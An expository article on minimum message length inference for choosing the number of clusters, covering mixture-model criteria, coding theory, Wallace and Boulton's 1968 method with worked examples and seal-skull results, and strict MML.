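# Minimum message length, the number of clusters, and Solomonoff's universal induction

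## What does it mean to ask how many clusters there are?

Cluster analysis is the part of statistics that sorts things into groups when nobody has labelled them. A zoologist may have thirty measurements on each of two hundred skulls, with no record of species or sex, and want to know how many kinds of animal the collection holds. Chris Wallace and David Boulton of the University of Sydney proposed one way to answer such questions, minimum message length (MML), in *An information measure for classification* (1968). They held that the best grouping is the one that gives the shortest complete record of the measurements, when the record must also describe the groups.

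Old Faithful, the geyser in Yellowstone National Park, is a standard test case. The data give the duration of 272 eruptions and the wait before the next one. Plotted against each other, these measurements form two clouds of points. One cloud departs a little from the regular oval that statisticians usually assume, and three ovals fit the points more closely than two. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert, 2018) uses these data to show two respectable criteria giving different answers, three under one and two under the other.

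### Why fit alone cannot choose the number

Most statistical treatments of clustering start from a mixture model, which is a probability distribution formed as a weighted sum of simpler ones:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, f(x \mid \theta_k), \qquad w_k > 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

Each $f(x \mid \theta_k)$ is a component with weight $w_k$ and parameters $\theta_k$. For the bell-shaped normal (Gaussian) distribution, the parameters are a mean and a spread. The formula describes a two-step process that first selects component $k$ with probability $w_k$ and then draws the observation $x$ from that component. The observer sees $x$ but not $k$.

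A component is a term in this formula, while a cluster is a group of things that it is useful or correct to treat as one kind. Much of the trouble comes from the standard practice, which *CliPS* (2026) describes, of equating the two and counting components to find the number of clusters.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data. For $n$ independent observations, a mixture's likelihood is the product of the $n$ values $p(x_i)$. Let $L_K$ be the largest likelihood that any mixture of $K$ components can reach. Then $L_{K+1}$ is never smaller than $L_K$, because splitting one component of the best $K$-component mixture into two identical copies that share its weight gives a mixture of $K+1$ components with the same likelihood. With real data, $L_{K+1}$ is nearly always larger, because the extra component can move to where the fit is worst.

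For example, Celeux and colleagues fit three components to a much-studied set of enzyme measurements, and one large component has mean 0.19 and weight 0.61. In one of their four-component fits, this component is split into two, with means 0.16 and 0.26 and weights 0.38 and 0.23, but the overall curve barely changes. Normal components can cause a worse problem. If one is centred on a single observation, the density there grows without limit as the component's spread shrinks towards zero.

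If we choose the number of clusters only by how well they fit the data, we will always choose the largest number allowed. Schwarz (1978) made the same point about models in general in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, and concluded that maximum likelihood cannot be the right way to formalize choosing the "right" dimension.

### The usual remedies

Taxonomists in the 1960s often joined the most similar things first, built up a tree, and cut it at some chosen level of similarity. The branches at the cut are the clusters, so whoever chooses the level also chooses the number. The other common remedies keep the likelihood and charge for complexity. Let $\nu_K$ be the number of free parameters in a mixture of $K$ components. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike put forward in 1974, charges one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. The Bayesian information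 criterion (BIC), which is Schwarz's, charges half the logarithm of the sample size:

$$\mathrm{AIC}(K) = \log L_K - \nu_K, \qquad \mathrm{BIC}(K) = \log L_K - \frac{\nu_K}{2}\log n.$$

In this form, the best $K$ has the highest score. Many authors multiply the score by 2 or −2, and with −2 the lowest score is best. BIC is the stricter of the two criteria when there are at least eight observations. According to *Turtle shell clustering* (2026), it remains the most common criterion for choosing the number of components.

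Schwarz derived the half-logarithm by averaging the likelihood over a prior, the probability distribution given to the parameters before the data are seen, instead of taking the likelihood at its peak. As $n$ grows, the data confine each parameter to a range whose width shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The share of the prior that still fits well shrinks with it, so each parameter lowers the log of the averaged likelihood, relative to the log of the peak, by about $\tfrac12 \log n$. The shape of the prior contributes only a bounded amount, which is why no prior appears in the formula. Schwarz's proof covers a regular family of models that excludes mixtures, because the data cannot determine the parameters of a component whose weight is zero. Later work has partly filled this gap, and Celeux and colleagues report a proof that BIC finds the true number of components, given enough data, when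 the component densities are bounded.

The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) adds a charge for ambiguity. Christophe Biernacki, Gilles Celeux and Gérard Govaert proposed it in *Assessing a Mixture Model for Clustering with the Integrated Classification Likelihood*. If $\tau_{ik}$ is the probability that observation $i$ came from component $k$, then approximately

$$\mathrm{ICL}(K) = \mathrm{BIC}(K) - \Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tau_{ik}\log \tau_{ik}\Big).$$

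The bracketed term is an entropy, which measures how uncertain the cluster assignments are. It is near zero when every observation clearly belongs to one cluster, and it rises to $n \log K$ when every observation is equally likely to belong to any of the $K$ clusters.

For the two-dimensional geyser data, a third normal component adds six parameters: two means, three numbers for its spread and tilt, and a weight. AIC therefore favours three components over two only if the third raises the natural logarithm of the likelihood by more than 6, and BIC only if the rise exceeds $3 \ln 272 \approx 16.8$. Celeux and colleagues found that BIC slightly favours three components. ICL clearly favours two, because the extra component overlaps one of the others. They interpret the third component as a correction for the irregular shape of one cloud, not as another kind of eruption.

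When the assumed shapes are right, the criteria mostly agree. *Integrative Learning of Quantum Dot Intensity Fluctuations under Excitation* (2025) ran a simulation with three true clusters and 100 runs per setting. All three criteria gave three clusters in most runs under almost all settings, and AIC was the most likely to give too many. Wrong shapes can make the criteria disagree more. In *Combining Mixture Components for Clustering*, Baudry, Raftery and colleagues (2008) drew 600 points from six normal components, two pairs of which cross, so the plot appears to show four groups. BIC gave six and ICL gave four. They then allowed only components whose axes run parallel to the axes of the plot. On the same points, BIC now gave ten, because it takes several of these components to cover a tilted oval, while ICL still gave four.

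BIC works as intended in both runs. It counts the components needed to approximate the distribution, and that number depends on which component shapes are allowed. Some statisticians instead define a cluster as a peak in the overall density, regardless of components. *Mixture model modal clustering* (2016) contains a sample from a single lopsided distribution that takes three normal components to fit but has only one peak. "How many clusters are there?" is not a definite question until someone specifies what a cluster's distribution may look like and what the count is for. Celeux and colleagues even call the question ill-posed.

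### Code lengths and probabilities

MML also penalizes complexity, but it measures the penalty in message length, so it needs a way to convert probabilities into lengths. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, provided one in 1948. A fair coin tossed $n$ times has $2^n$ equally likely results, each with probability $2^{-n}$, and naming one of them takes $n$ binary digits. In general, the ideal code word for an event of probability $p$ has length $-\log p$. This length is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nits, each about 1.44 bits, if it is natural.

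The receiver must also be able to tell where one word stops and the next begins. A prefix code guarantees this, because no word in it is the beginning of another. Dowe (2010), in *MML, Hybrid Bayesian Network Graphical Models, Statistical Consistency, Invariance and Uniqueness*, gives the set 0, 01, 11 as an example of a code without this property. A receiver who sees a 0 followed by a run of 1s cannot decode the first word until the run ends. Here is a prefix code for four events.

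| Event | Probability | Code word | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The average length is 1.75 bits, against 2 bits for the plain code 00, 01, 10, 11. Kraft's inequality gives the limit on such savings. A binary prefix code with word lengths $l_1, \dots, l_m$ exists if and only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} 2^{-l_i} \le 1.$$

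The sum in the table is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\tfrac18 = 1$, the maximum for a prefix code. Shortening D's codeword to two bits would raise the sum to $1\tfrac18$, so another codeword would have to get longer.

Conversely, any set of lengths that satisfies the inequality defines a set of probabilities $2^{-l_i}$, so anyone who designs a code for hypotheses also chooses a prior over them, even if unintentionally. Real code words have whole numbers of digits, but MML users keep fractional lengths because they only need to calculate the message's length, not send the message.

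### From the shortest message to the most probable hypothesis

Let $H$ be a hypothesis and $D$ the data. Bayes's theorem gives the posterior probability of $H$, its probability in the light of $D$, from its prior probability and its likelihood. Three lines then connect it with message length:

$$\Pr(H \mid D) = \frac{\Pr(H)\,\Pr(D \mid H)}{\Pr(D)}$$

$$-\log \Pr(H \mid D) = -\log \Pr(H) - \log \Pr(D \mid H) + \log \Pr(D)$$

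$$\arg\max_H \Pr(H \mid D) = \arg\min_H \big[-\log \Pr(H) - \log \Pr(D \mid H)\big]$$

The last step holds because $\Pr(D)$ is the same for every $H$. The first term in the bracket is the length of a message that names the hypothesis, and the second is the length of the data in the code that would be best if the hypothesis were true. A hypothesis with prior probability 1/8 takes 3 bits to name and one with prior probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, so the less probable one has the shorter total message only if it saves more than 2 bits on the data. Each bit of difference in total length doubles the odds, so a hypothesis whose message is 10 bits shorter is 1,024 times as probable given the data.

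This works for hypotheses that one can list, each with a prior probability above zero, such as "there are three clusters". It does not work for a claim that the second cluster has a mean of exactly $\mu$, where $\mu$ may be any real number, because a continuous prior gives each exact value probability zero and writing one out would take infinitely many digits.

If we replace the prior probability with a prior density and choose the parameter value with the highest posterior density, the choice depends on how we write the parameter. Suppose $n$ readings come from a normal distribution with known mean, the sum of their squared deviations from it is $S$, and the prior is flat over the standard deviation $\sigma$. The posterior density of $\sigma$ peaks where $\sigma^2 = S/n$. If we express the same prior and data in terms of the variance $v = \sigma^2$, the density peaks at $v = S/(n+1)$. With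 four readings, the two estimates of the variance are $S/4$ and $S/5$. The peak moves because relabelling the hypotheses changes their densities, though not their probabilities.

Lloyd Allison's remedy, in *On MML* (2011), is to recognise that nobody measures or estimates a continuous quantity with perfect precision. A reading has an accuracy of $\pm\varepsilon/2$, so it has a probability rather than just a density. This removes the problem of the infinitely narrow component, since no probability can exceed one. A parameter can likewise be known only to within some $\pm\delta/2$, and that interval has a prior probability above zero, so Bayes's theorem applies unchanged. The data come with $\varepsilon$, but someone must choose $\delta$, and that choice determines which hypotheses the message can state. For this reason Allison rejects the common claim that MML is just the search for the highest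 posterior density, though he allows that one might call it that search "done properly". Dowe describes the MML hypothesis as the most probable one, which is right once the precision has been fixed.

### Two histories

The link between brevity and inference has two separate origins in the 1960s, one of them in the theory of computation. Ray Solomonoff (in 1960 and 1964), Andrei Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1966) independently proposed judging a string of symbols by the computer programs that print it. Kolmogorov and Chaitin defined the string's complexity as the length of the shortest such program. Solomonoff wanted to predict how a string would continue, so he used the programs to assign it a probability.

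The other origin is taxonomy. Williams and Lance (1985), who wrote some of the early classification software, remembered 1966 as a milestone, when computers had become fast enough for real problems and people in Australia, England and America began to write programs. Wallace and Boulton complained that different measures of similarity led to significantly different classifications, and that users usually had to pick whichever classification looked most useful. They wanted a measure of a classification's quality that did not depend on the method used to produce it. According to Dowe, Wallace approached the problem as a Bayesian and Boulton as an advocate of concise coding, and they discovered that the two approaches were equivalent. Their 1968 paper cites Shannon, taxonomists and statisticians, but not Solomonoff, Kolmogorov or Chaitin. In 1999 Wallace and Dowe set out the formal connection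 to the work of those three.

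## How does the length of a message settle the number of clusters?

Wallace (2003) recalled in *A Brief History of MML* that the 1968 paper began with a geologist friend who had sediment samples from many oil wells and wanted to know what kinds there were. Wallace gave the problem to Boulton, a master's student whose project on fast computer circuits had reached a dead end. Boulton thought of a theory as a concise way of writing down facts. His favourite example was the periodic table, where knowing an element's column tells you a good deal about its chemistry. Classification works the same way. A thing's class gives most of its properties roughly, so only the deviations remain to be recorded.

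Wallace and Boulton scored a finished classification by the length of the record of the data it allows, regardless of how the classification was made. A taxonomist's tree, a computer program's output and a guess could therefore all be scored on the same scale. They call a cluster a "class".

### What the message contains

Suppose there are $S$ things, each with $D$ measurements, which they call attributes. The receiver already knows $S$, $D$, what kind of quantity each attribute is, how accurately it was measured, and roughly what range it covers. The sender then transmits five items:

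1. the number of classes, $T$;
2. a dictionary of class names;
3. a description of how the attributes are distributed in each class;
4. the name of the class to which each thing belongs;
5. each thing's attribute values, in the code suited to its class.

The first three items describe the classes, and the last two describe the things. Describing the classes in more detail allows a shorter description of the things, so the best classification is a compromise between the two.

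The number of classes, $T$, carries no penalty of its own. Wallace and Boulton treated every number from 1 to 100 as equally likely, so stating $T$ takes $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nits whatever its value, and they left this constant out. The penalty for extra classes comes entirely from the other items in the message.

### The cost of the class names

Each thing needs a label for its class, and the labels are shortest overall when common classes have short ones. If class $t$ has $n_t$ members and a share $p_t = n_t/S$ of the total, its label should be $-\ln p_t$ nits long. The receiver doesn't know the shares, however, so the sender must state them first, in the dictionary. Stating them exactly would be wasteful. Wallace and Boulton worked out how coarsely to round them so that the dictionary and the slightly imperfect labels together take the least space. The total for the dictionary and all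 the labels is

$$\frac{T-1}{2}\Big(\ln\frac{S}{12}+1\Big) - \ln (T-1)! - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(n_t+\tfrac12\Big)\ln p_t .$$

The largest part is the length of the labels, $-\sum n_t \ln p_t$. For $S$ things in $T$ equal classes, this is $S\ln T$, so 100 things need 69 nits with two classes, 110 with three and 139 with four.

Most of the rest of the length comes from the dictionary. It has to state $T-1$ shares, since the last follows from the others, and each adds about half the logarithm of $S$. The term $-\ln(T-1)!$ shortens the message slightly. Because the shares must add up to one, the set of possible shares has a volume of $1/(T-1)!$, which shrinks as $T$ grows, so fewer rounded values are needed to cover it. For 100 things in two equal classes, the optimal dictionary distinguishes only about six values of the share. Naming one of them takes 1.75 nits, and the mismatch between the rounded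 share and the real one adds another half a nit on average.

### The cost of a measurement

Wallace and Boulton assumed that a continuous attribute, such as a length, follows a normal distribution within a class, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The sender states $\mu$ to the nearest $b$ within a range of size $a$, which adds $\ln(a/b)$ to the message length, and $\sigma$ to the nearest $c$ within a range of size $r$, which adds $\ln(r/c)$. Each of the $n$ readings in the class, recorded to the nearest $\varepsilon$, adds minus the logarithm of its probability.

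Coarser rounding of the mean saves $\ln b$ but puts the stated mean off the true centre of the class. The squared error averages $b^2/12$, and this lengthens the code for the readings by $nb^2/(24\sigma^2)$. The sum of the two effects is smallest when

$$b = \sigma\sqrt{12/n}.$$

A class of 50 things with a standard deviation of 1 should therefore have its mean stated only to the nearest half or so. Similar reasoning gives $c = \hat\sigma\sqrt{6/(n-1)}$ for the standard deviation, about 0.35 for the same class. Putting these choices back gives the expected cost of one attribute in one class, which is the paper's equation 29:

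$$\ln\left(\frac{a\,r}{\hat\sigma^2}\sqrt{\frac{n(n-1)}{72}}\right) + n\left(\ln\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\hat\sigma}{\varepsilon}+\frac12\right)+\frac12 .$$

The first term is the length needed to state the mean and standard deviation. It grows like $\ln n$, with $\frac{1}{2}\ln n$ for each of the two parameters. Schwarz derived the same rate in a different way ten years later, although here $n$ counts only the members of the class. The second term is the length needed to encode the readings. The final half nit is the average extra length from rounding the standard deviation. The last line of the printed derivation omits this half nit by mistake.

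Here $\hat\sigma$ is the sample standard deviation with $n-1$ as the divisor, where maximum likelihood would use $n$. The divisor differs because a narrower class needs a more precisely stated mean, so the message is shortest when $\sigma$ is slightly larger than its best-fitting value. Statisticians often use $n-1$ to reduce bias, and Wallace and Boulton noted that their estimate was less biased than the maximum likelihood one.

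Unordered attributes with a few possible states, such as colour, are encoded like class names. For each class, the sender needs a label for each state and a small dictionary for those labels. The paper estimates the share of a state as $(m+1)/(n+M)$, where $m$ of the $n$ members show it and there are $M$ possible states. If none of ten members is brown and there are four colours, the estimate for brown is 1/14, so a new brown item is unlikely to belong to the class but can still join it. Other researchers were using two conflicting formulas for the information in such a list of states. Boulton and Wallace (1969), in *The information content of a multistate distribution*, traced the difference to how much the receiver has to know beforehand. When the information needed to convey that knowledge is counted, the formulas are essentially equivalent.

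Wallace and Boulton assumed that attributes are uncorrelated within a class, so each attribute of each class adds separately to the message length. This simplifies the calculation, but two correlated measurements form a tilted oval, and it can take several classes with upright ovals to cover it, as in the simulation by Baudry and colleagues. Wallace and Boulton expected considerable advantages from allowing correlations and hoped to do so in a later paper.

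### Why the total has a minimum

Adding a class lengthens the labels, the dictionary, and the list of means and standard deviations. But the classes can then be narrower, which shortens the code for the readings by reducing the term $n\ln\hat\sigma$. The saving is large when the new division follows a real gap in the data and small when it splits a single cloud of points.

Wallace and Boulton put the case for a minimum more strongly. They held that the description of the things, including their labels, gets steadily shorter as classes are added, so it could never determine the number of classes by itself. On their account, the total length has a minimum only because the message must also describe the classes.

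This claim is not quite right when each reading is assigned outright to one class. Splitting a normal class down the middle adds $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nits to each member's label, while the narrower halves shorten the description of each reading by only about 0.51 nits, so the longer labels are enough to rule out the split. The claim does hold for chance clumps in a finite sample. If a few finely recorded readings happen to lie almost on top of one another, a very narrow class around them can shorten their descriptions by more than it lengthens the labels. Then only the length needed to state the new mean and standard deviation, which must be very precise for so narrow a class, keeps the number of classes from climbing.

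### A worked example

Suppose we have 100 things with a single attribute, drawn from two equal groups. Each group is normal with standard deviation 1, and their centres are a distance $d$ apart. We assume the sample matches its expected proportions exactly. As in the paper, the range for a class mean is four times the standard deviation of the whole population, and the range for a class standard deviation is equal to the population's standard deviation. The message includes the term $100\ln(\sqrt{2\pi}/\varepsilon)$ whether there is one class or two, so we can leave it out. For readings accurate to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this term is about 322 nits.

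Let $d=5$. The whole population has variance $1 + d^2/4 = 7.25$ and standard deviation 2.693. With one class there are no labels, and the message costs

$$\ln\Big(4\sqrt{\tfrac{100\times 99}{72}}\Big) + 100\big(\ln 2.693+\tfrac12\big)+\tfrac12 = 3.85+149.05+0.50 \approx 153.4.$$

With two classes each thing goes to the class with the higher density at its position, which means cutting the population at the midpoint. The cut moves the few stragglers from each group into the other class and makes the classes slightly narrower than the groups, with a standard deviation of 0.990. The dictionary and labels cost

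$$\tfrac12\big(\ln\tfrac{100}{12}+1\big) + 101\ln 2 = 1.56+70.01 = 71.57,$$

and each class of 50 costs

$$\ln\Big(\tfrac{4\times 7.25}{0.980}\sqrt{\tfrac{50\times 49}{72}}\Big)+50\big(\ln 0.990+\tfrac12\big)+\tfrac12 = 5.15+24.49+0.50 = 30.14.$$

The total for two classes is about 131.9 nits, 21.5 fewer than for one. For $d=3$, the population's standard deviation is 1.803, and cutting at the midpoint leaves classes with a standard deviation of 0.906. The table gives both cases in nits, with each entry rounded separately.

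| Item | $d=5$, one class | $d=5$, two classes | $d=3$, one class | $d=3$, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the things | 0 | 69.3 | 0 | 69.3 |
| Dictionary | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Class means | 2.4 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Class standard deviations | 1.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Readings | 149.1 | 49.0 | 108.9 | 40.1 |
| **Total** | **153.4** | **131.9** | **113.3** | **121.7** |

When the centres are five standard deviations apart, two classes save 100 nits on the readings and add 78.5 nits elsewhere in the message. At three standard deviations, they save only 68.8 nits and add 77.3, so the shortest message has one class.

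At $d=5$, adding a third class by splitting one of the two at its centre lengthens the labels by 34.7 nits and the dictionary and class descriptions by 8.2, but shortens the readings by only 25.8. The total rises to about 149 nits, so the two-class message is the shortest of the three.

Each nit of difference in length multiplies the odds by $e \approx 2.72$. At $d=5$ the odds are about two billion to one in favour of two classes over one. At $d=3$ they are about 4,700 to one in favour of one class, even though the data came from two groups. This wrong answer arises partly because the two-class hypothesis also includes a definite class for each of the 100 things, even those near the midpoint that could belong to either.

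Wallace and Boulton pointed out that the description of the classes lengthens only with the logarithm of $S$, while the description of the things lengthens in proportion to $S$, so the measure should pick out more weakly separated classes as $S$ increases. In the example, the distance between centres at which two classes start to give the shorter message falls from about 3.6 standard deviations with 100 things to about 3.1 with 1,000, but it never drops below about 3.04, however large the sample. At $d=3$, the label adds 0.693 nits per thing and the narrower class removes only 0.688, so every extra thing makes the division slightly worse.

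The cause is stating each thing's class outright, which *Mixtures* compares to replacing overlapping distributions with truncated ones that do not overlap. Wallace abandoned this practice in the 1980s, according to *Wallace's approach to unsupervised learning* (Jorgensen and McLachlan, 2008).

### Snob and the seal skulls

Wallace and Boulton wrote a program called Snob, for the University of Sydney's KDF 9 computer, that searches for the shortest message but is not guaranteed to find it. Dowe's *Snob page* attributes the name to Wallace's joke that the program makes "arbitrary class distinctions".

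They tested the program on one set of data that already had an established classification. Judith King of the British Museum had supplied about 30 measurements on each of 217 fur seal skulls, of both sexes, from six species of the genus *Arctocephalus* as zoologists then counted them. The program was given the measurements but not the animals' sex or where they were caught. It determined the number of classes itself and found seven. The published table includes 213 of the 217 skulls.

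| Program's class | Skulls | Largest groups in it | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 28 *doriferus* males, 9 *pusillus* males | none |
| 2 | 18 | 17 *tropicalis gazella* females | 1 female |
| 3 | 36 | 23 *australis* males | 13 males of three other species |
| 4 | 26 | 12 *forsteri* males, 7 *tropicalis tropicalis* males, 7 *australis* males | none |
| 5 | 19 | 10 *doriferus* females, 5 *pusillus* females | 4 females |
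| 6 | 61 | 59 *tropicalis gazella* males | 2 males |
| 7 | 16 | 8 *tropicalis tropicalis* females, 7 *tropicalis tropicalis* males | 1 female |

Six of the seven classes contain only one sex, and most correspond fairly well to one sex of one species, or of two species that look alike. Dividing the collection by species and sex gives twelve groups, but several were tiny. There were only two *forsteri* females and three *australis* females, and a class for either would have needed its own mean and standard deviation for every measurement.

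Wallace and Boulton discussed three exceptions. Seven of the fifteen *tropicalis tropicalis* males shared a class with the females of their own species. These were the younger males, whose skulls look more like those of females, and Wallace and Boulton thought youth also explained most of the males wrongly placed in class 3. The rest of the *tropicalis tropicalis* males mostly shared class 4 with the *forsteri* males. Wallace and Boulton attributed this to small samples and to real similarity between the two groups, whose means seldom differed by more than about 0.5 standard deviations on any measurement.

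The remaining exception was that the program could not separate *A. pusillus* from *A. doriferus* and divided their skulls only by sex. Among skulls of the same sex, the means of the two species seldom differed by more than about 0.3 standard deviations on any measurement, and the authors found it hard to see any difference by eye.

Zoologists have since come to agree with the program's grouping. King (1969), in *The identity of the fur seals of Australia*, still called the Australian animal *A. doriferus*. Jackson, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Mammals collected and illustrated by the Baudin Expedition to Australia and Timor*, list it as a subspecies, *Arctocephalus pusillus doriferus*. Wallace mentioned the change with some satisfaction in 2003.

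The program would probably have merged the two even if they were separate species, so the merger shouldn't count as a correct prediction. Suppose there were equal numbers of each and they differed by 0.3 standard deviations on all 30 measurements, with the measurements varying independently. Dividing them would shorten the description of the measurements by about 0.55 nits per skull, but the labels would add 0.69. More skulls wouldn't change that. The merger therefore shows that the skulls are similar, but it doesn't show how many species there are.

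The skulls are an encouraging but limited test of whether message length can settle the number of classes. The program recovered much of the division by sex and species without being given either, or the number of classes. But this was a single collection, and Wallace and Boulton had not yet applied their measure to classifications produced by other methods. They also did not print the message lengths for six or eight classes, so a reader cannot tell how much shorter the message was with seven.

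They compared their method with others only in theory. Lance and Williams's earlier information statistic measured how much shorter the record becomes when two classes have separate codes. It left out the length needed to say which class each thing is in and to describe the codes, and these lengths limit the number of classes. Grouping things by squared distance from the centre of their class is also a special case of maximum likelihood, one that assumes that all classes are equally common and that every attribute has the same spread in every class.

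Wallace and Boulton's measure makes neither assumption and does not need a measure of similarity between two things. It depends only on how probable a thing's measurements are for a member of a given class. But they admitted that in a recent comparison on plants of the genus *Stylosanthes*, a purely empirical method with no obvious statistical basis best matched accepted taxonomy.

### The class description as a prior

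Wallace and Boulton also connected their message with Bayes's theorem. They interpreted the length of the dictionary and class descriptions as minus the logarithm of the prior probability of the shares and class distributions, and the rest of the message as giving the likelihood.

They expected an objection, because many statisticians at the time rejected priors as unknowable. They replied that the prior probability of a parameter lying near the value $x$ is $f(x)\,dx$, where $f$ is the prior density and $dx$ is the width of the interval. In their formulas $f$ is flat over a range based on the spread of the data. They argued that the terms that count come from $dx$, not from the shape of $f$. This width is the precision with which the message has to state each parameter, and the data determine it.

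Wallace had met the idea as a physics student. In a 2003 talk he described a seminar at which a group reported that the intensity of one kind of cosmic ray rose and fell with the time of day measured by the stars. The result had only a one in a hundred chance of arising by accident. But the data fitted only if the peak fell within a window of about two hours, and the group would have been just as excited by a peak in any of the other eleven windows of the day. Wallace reckoned the real chance of an accident at about one in eight, and higher still if one counted the other patterns that would have impressed them. The effect disappeared over the next year's data. Stating the time of a peak to within two hours in 24 adds $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$ nits to the message, so a hypothesis that needs that statement must shorten the encoding of the data by more than that to be preferred.

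The reply is sound for the worked example. Doubling the range allowed for the means would add $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nits for each class and reduce the advantage of two classes at $d=5$ from 21.5 nits to 20.8. The range enters the formula only through its logarithm, so even a crude guess at it does little harm when there are many readings for each parameter.

It is weaker for data like the skulls. A class there has a mean and a standard deviation for each of about 30 measurements, so doubling every prior range adds $60\ln 2 \approx 42$ nits for each extra class. A group of ten skulls has 300 readings, so it must save about 0.14 nits on each to offset this. A well-separated group can easily do so, since a class standard deviation 13 per cent smaller saves that much. A group that differs only slightly from its neighbours may not, so the width of the prior can decide whether it counts as a class.

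## How precisely should each cluster's parameters be stated?

Wallace and Boulton rounded every class mean and standard deviation in their 1968 message. The rounding affects how many classes the shortest message has, because it determines how much each class description adds to the length. Wallace recalled in *Statistical and Inductive Inference by Minimum Message Length* (2005) that rounding was his starting point. He had wanted a Bayesian analysis that used discrete probabilities instead of prior densities, at whatever precision the data would support.

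### The best spacing for a mean

Suppose the receiver already knows the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a class with $n$ readings, and the sender has to state only its mean, to the nearest $s$ within a range of width $a$. As in the 1968 derivation, stating the mean takes $\ln(a/s)$ nits, and rounding it adds an average of $ns^2/(24\sigma^2)$ nits to the encoding of the readings. The total is shortest when $s=\sigma\sqrt{12/n}$.

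The best spacing is $\sigma$ with 12 readings and $\sigma/10$ with 1,200, so a hundred times as much data justifies one more decimal digit. The table gives lengths in nits for a range of $100\sigma$.

| Spacing | Stating the mean | Extra for readings, $n=12$ | Total, $n=12$ | Extra for readings, $n=1{,}200$ | Total, $n=1{,}200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | 4.61 | 0.50 | **5.11** | 50.00 | 54.61 |
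| $\sigma/10$ | 6.91 | 0.01 | 6.91 | 0.50 | **7.41** |
| $\sigma/100$ | 9.21 | 0.00 | 9.21 | 0.01 | 9.22 |

Stating a parameter too precisely lengthens the message much less than stating it too coarsely. With 1,200 readings, a grid for the mean that is ten times too fine adds 1.8 nits, while one ten times too coarse adds 47. At the best spacing, rounding the mean lengthens the encoded readings by half a nit on average, however many readings there are. The rounding error then has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{12}=\sigma/\sqrt n$, equal to the standard error of the sample mean.

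A receiver who wanted only the readings would not need an estimate of the mean. Wallace (1996), in *False Oracles and SMML Estimators*, calculated how much including one lengthens the message. At the best spacing, the message is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e/12)\approx 0.18$ nits longer than the shortest possible code, whatever $n$ and $\sigma$ are.

The excess adds up when there are many parameters, so the shape of the grid matters. Rounding two parameters separately divides the plane into rectangles, or squares if we measure each parameter in units of its own precision. With hexagons of the same area, points are on average a little closer to the centre of their cell. Let $\kappa_d$ be the average squared distance to the centre, per dimension, for cells of unit volume in $d$ dimensions. Then $\kappa_1 = 1/12 \approx 0.0833$. In two dimensions, squares give the same value and hexagons give $\kappa_2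 \approx 0.0802$.

For two parameters, the hexagons shorten the message by only 0.04 nits. But a class of seal skulls, with about 30 measurements, has about 60 parameters. Rounding them separately, as Wallace and Boulton did, leaves an excess of about 10.6 nits. Wallace showed that with the best arrangement the excess is at most about $\tfrac12\ln(\pi d)-0.577$, or 2.0 nits for $d=60$. The extra 8.5 nits from separate rounding multiply the odds against each extra class by about 5,000.

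### Strict minimum message length

An evenly spaced grid suits a flat prior and normal readings. In 1975 Wallace and Boulton gave a general definition, strict MML (SMML), that needs neither. The sender and receiver write their code book before they see any data, so it has to work for every possible data set. There are only countably many of these, because every measurement has limited accuracy.

The code book sorts all the possible data sets into groups $t_1, t_2, \dots$ and gives each group a single estimate, $\theta_j$. The sender finds the group that contains the actual data, names its estimate, and then encodes the data as if that estimate were true. Let $h(\theta)$ be the prior density and $p(y\mid\theta)$ the likelihood. Before anyone sees the data, the probability of data set $y$ is

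$$r(y)=\int h(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)\,d\theta ,$$

and the probability that the sender will use estimate $\theta_j$ is $q_j=\sum_{y\in t_j} r(y)$. The expected length of the message is

$$I_S=-\sum_j q_j\log q_j\;-\;\sum_j\sum_{y\in t_j} r(y)\log p(y\mid\theta_j).$$

The first term is the average length of the code for the estimate, and the second is the average length of the data encoded using that estimate. Merging two groups shortens the first and lengthens the second. Strict MML uses the groups and estimates that minimize the sum.

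Makalic and Schmidt (2022) work this out for coin tosses in *Introduction to minimum message length inference*. If all values for the chance of heads are equally likely beforehand, each number of heads in ten tosses, from 0 to 10, has probability 1/11. The best code book sorts these 11 outcomes into four groups.

| Heads in ten tosses | Stated chance of heads | Probability of using this estimate |
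|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/11 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.25 | 4/11 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.70 | 5/11 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/11 |

Its expected length is 3.65 bits. Putting all eleven counts in one group, with an estimate of one half, takes 5.01 bits. Giving each count its own group takes 4.92 bits (the article prints 9.84, but its formula gives 4.92). Stating the number of heads without an estimate would take $\log_2 11 = 3.46$ bits, so the estimate adds only 0.19 bits.

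Some of these values are strange as estimates. Five heads in ten tosses give an estimate of 0.70, but the mirror image of this code book is exactly as short and gives 0.30. Makalic and Schmidt say that such ties have no practical consequence, which is true of the message length but hardly of the estimate. After ten tails, the stated chance of heads is zero. Strict MML minimises the average message length over all outcomes, which does not guarantee a sensible estimate for each one. The grid gets finer with more data, but slowly. For 30 tosses, the best code book has six groups, and 15 heads still give an estimate of 0.63.

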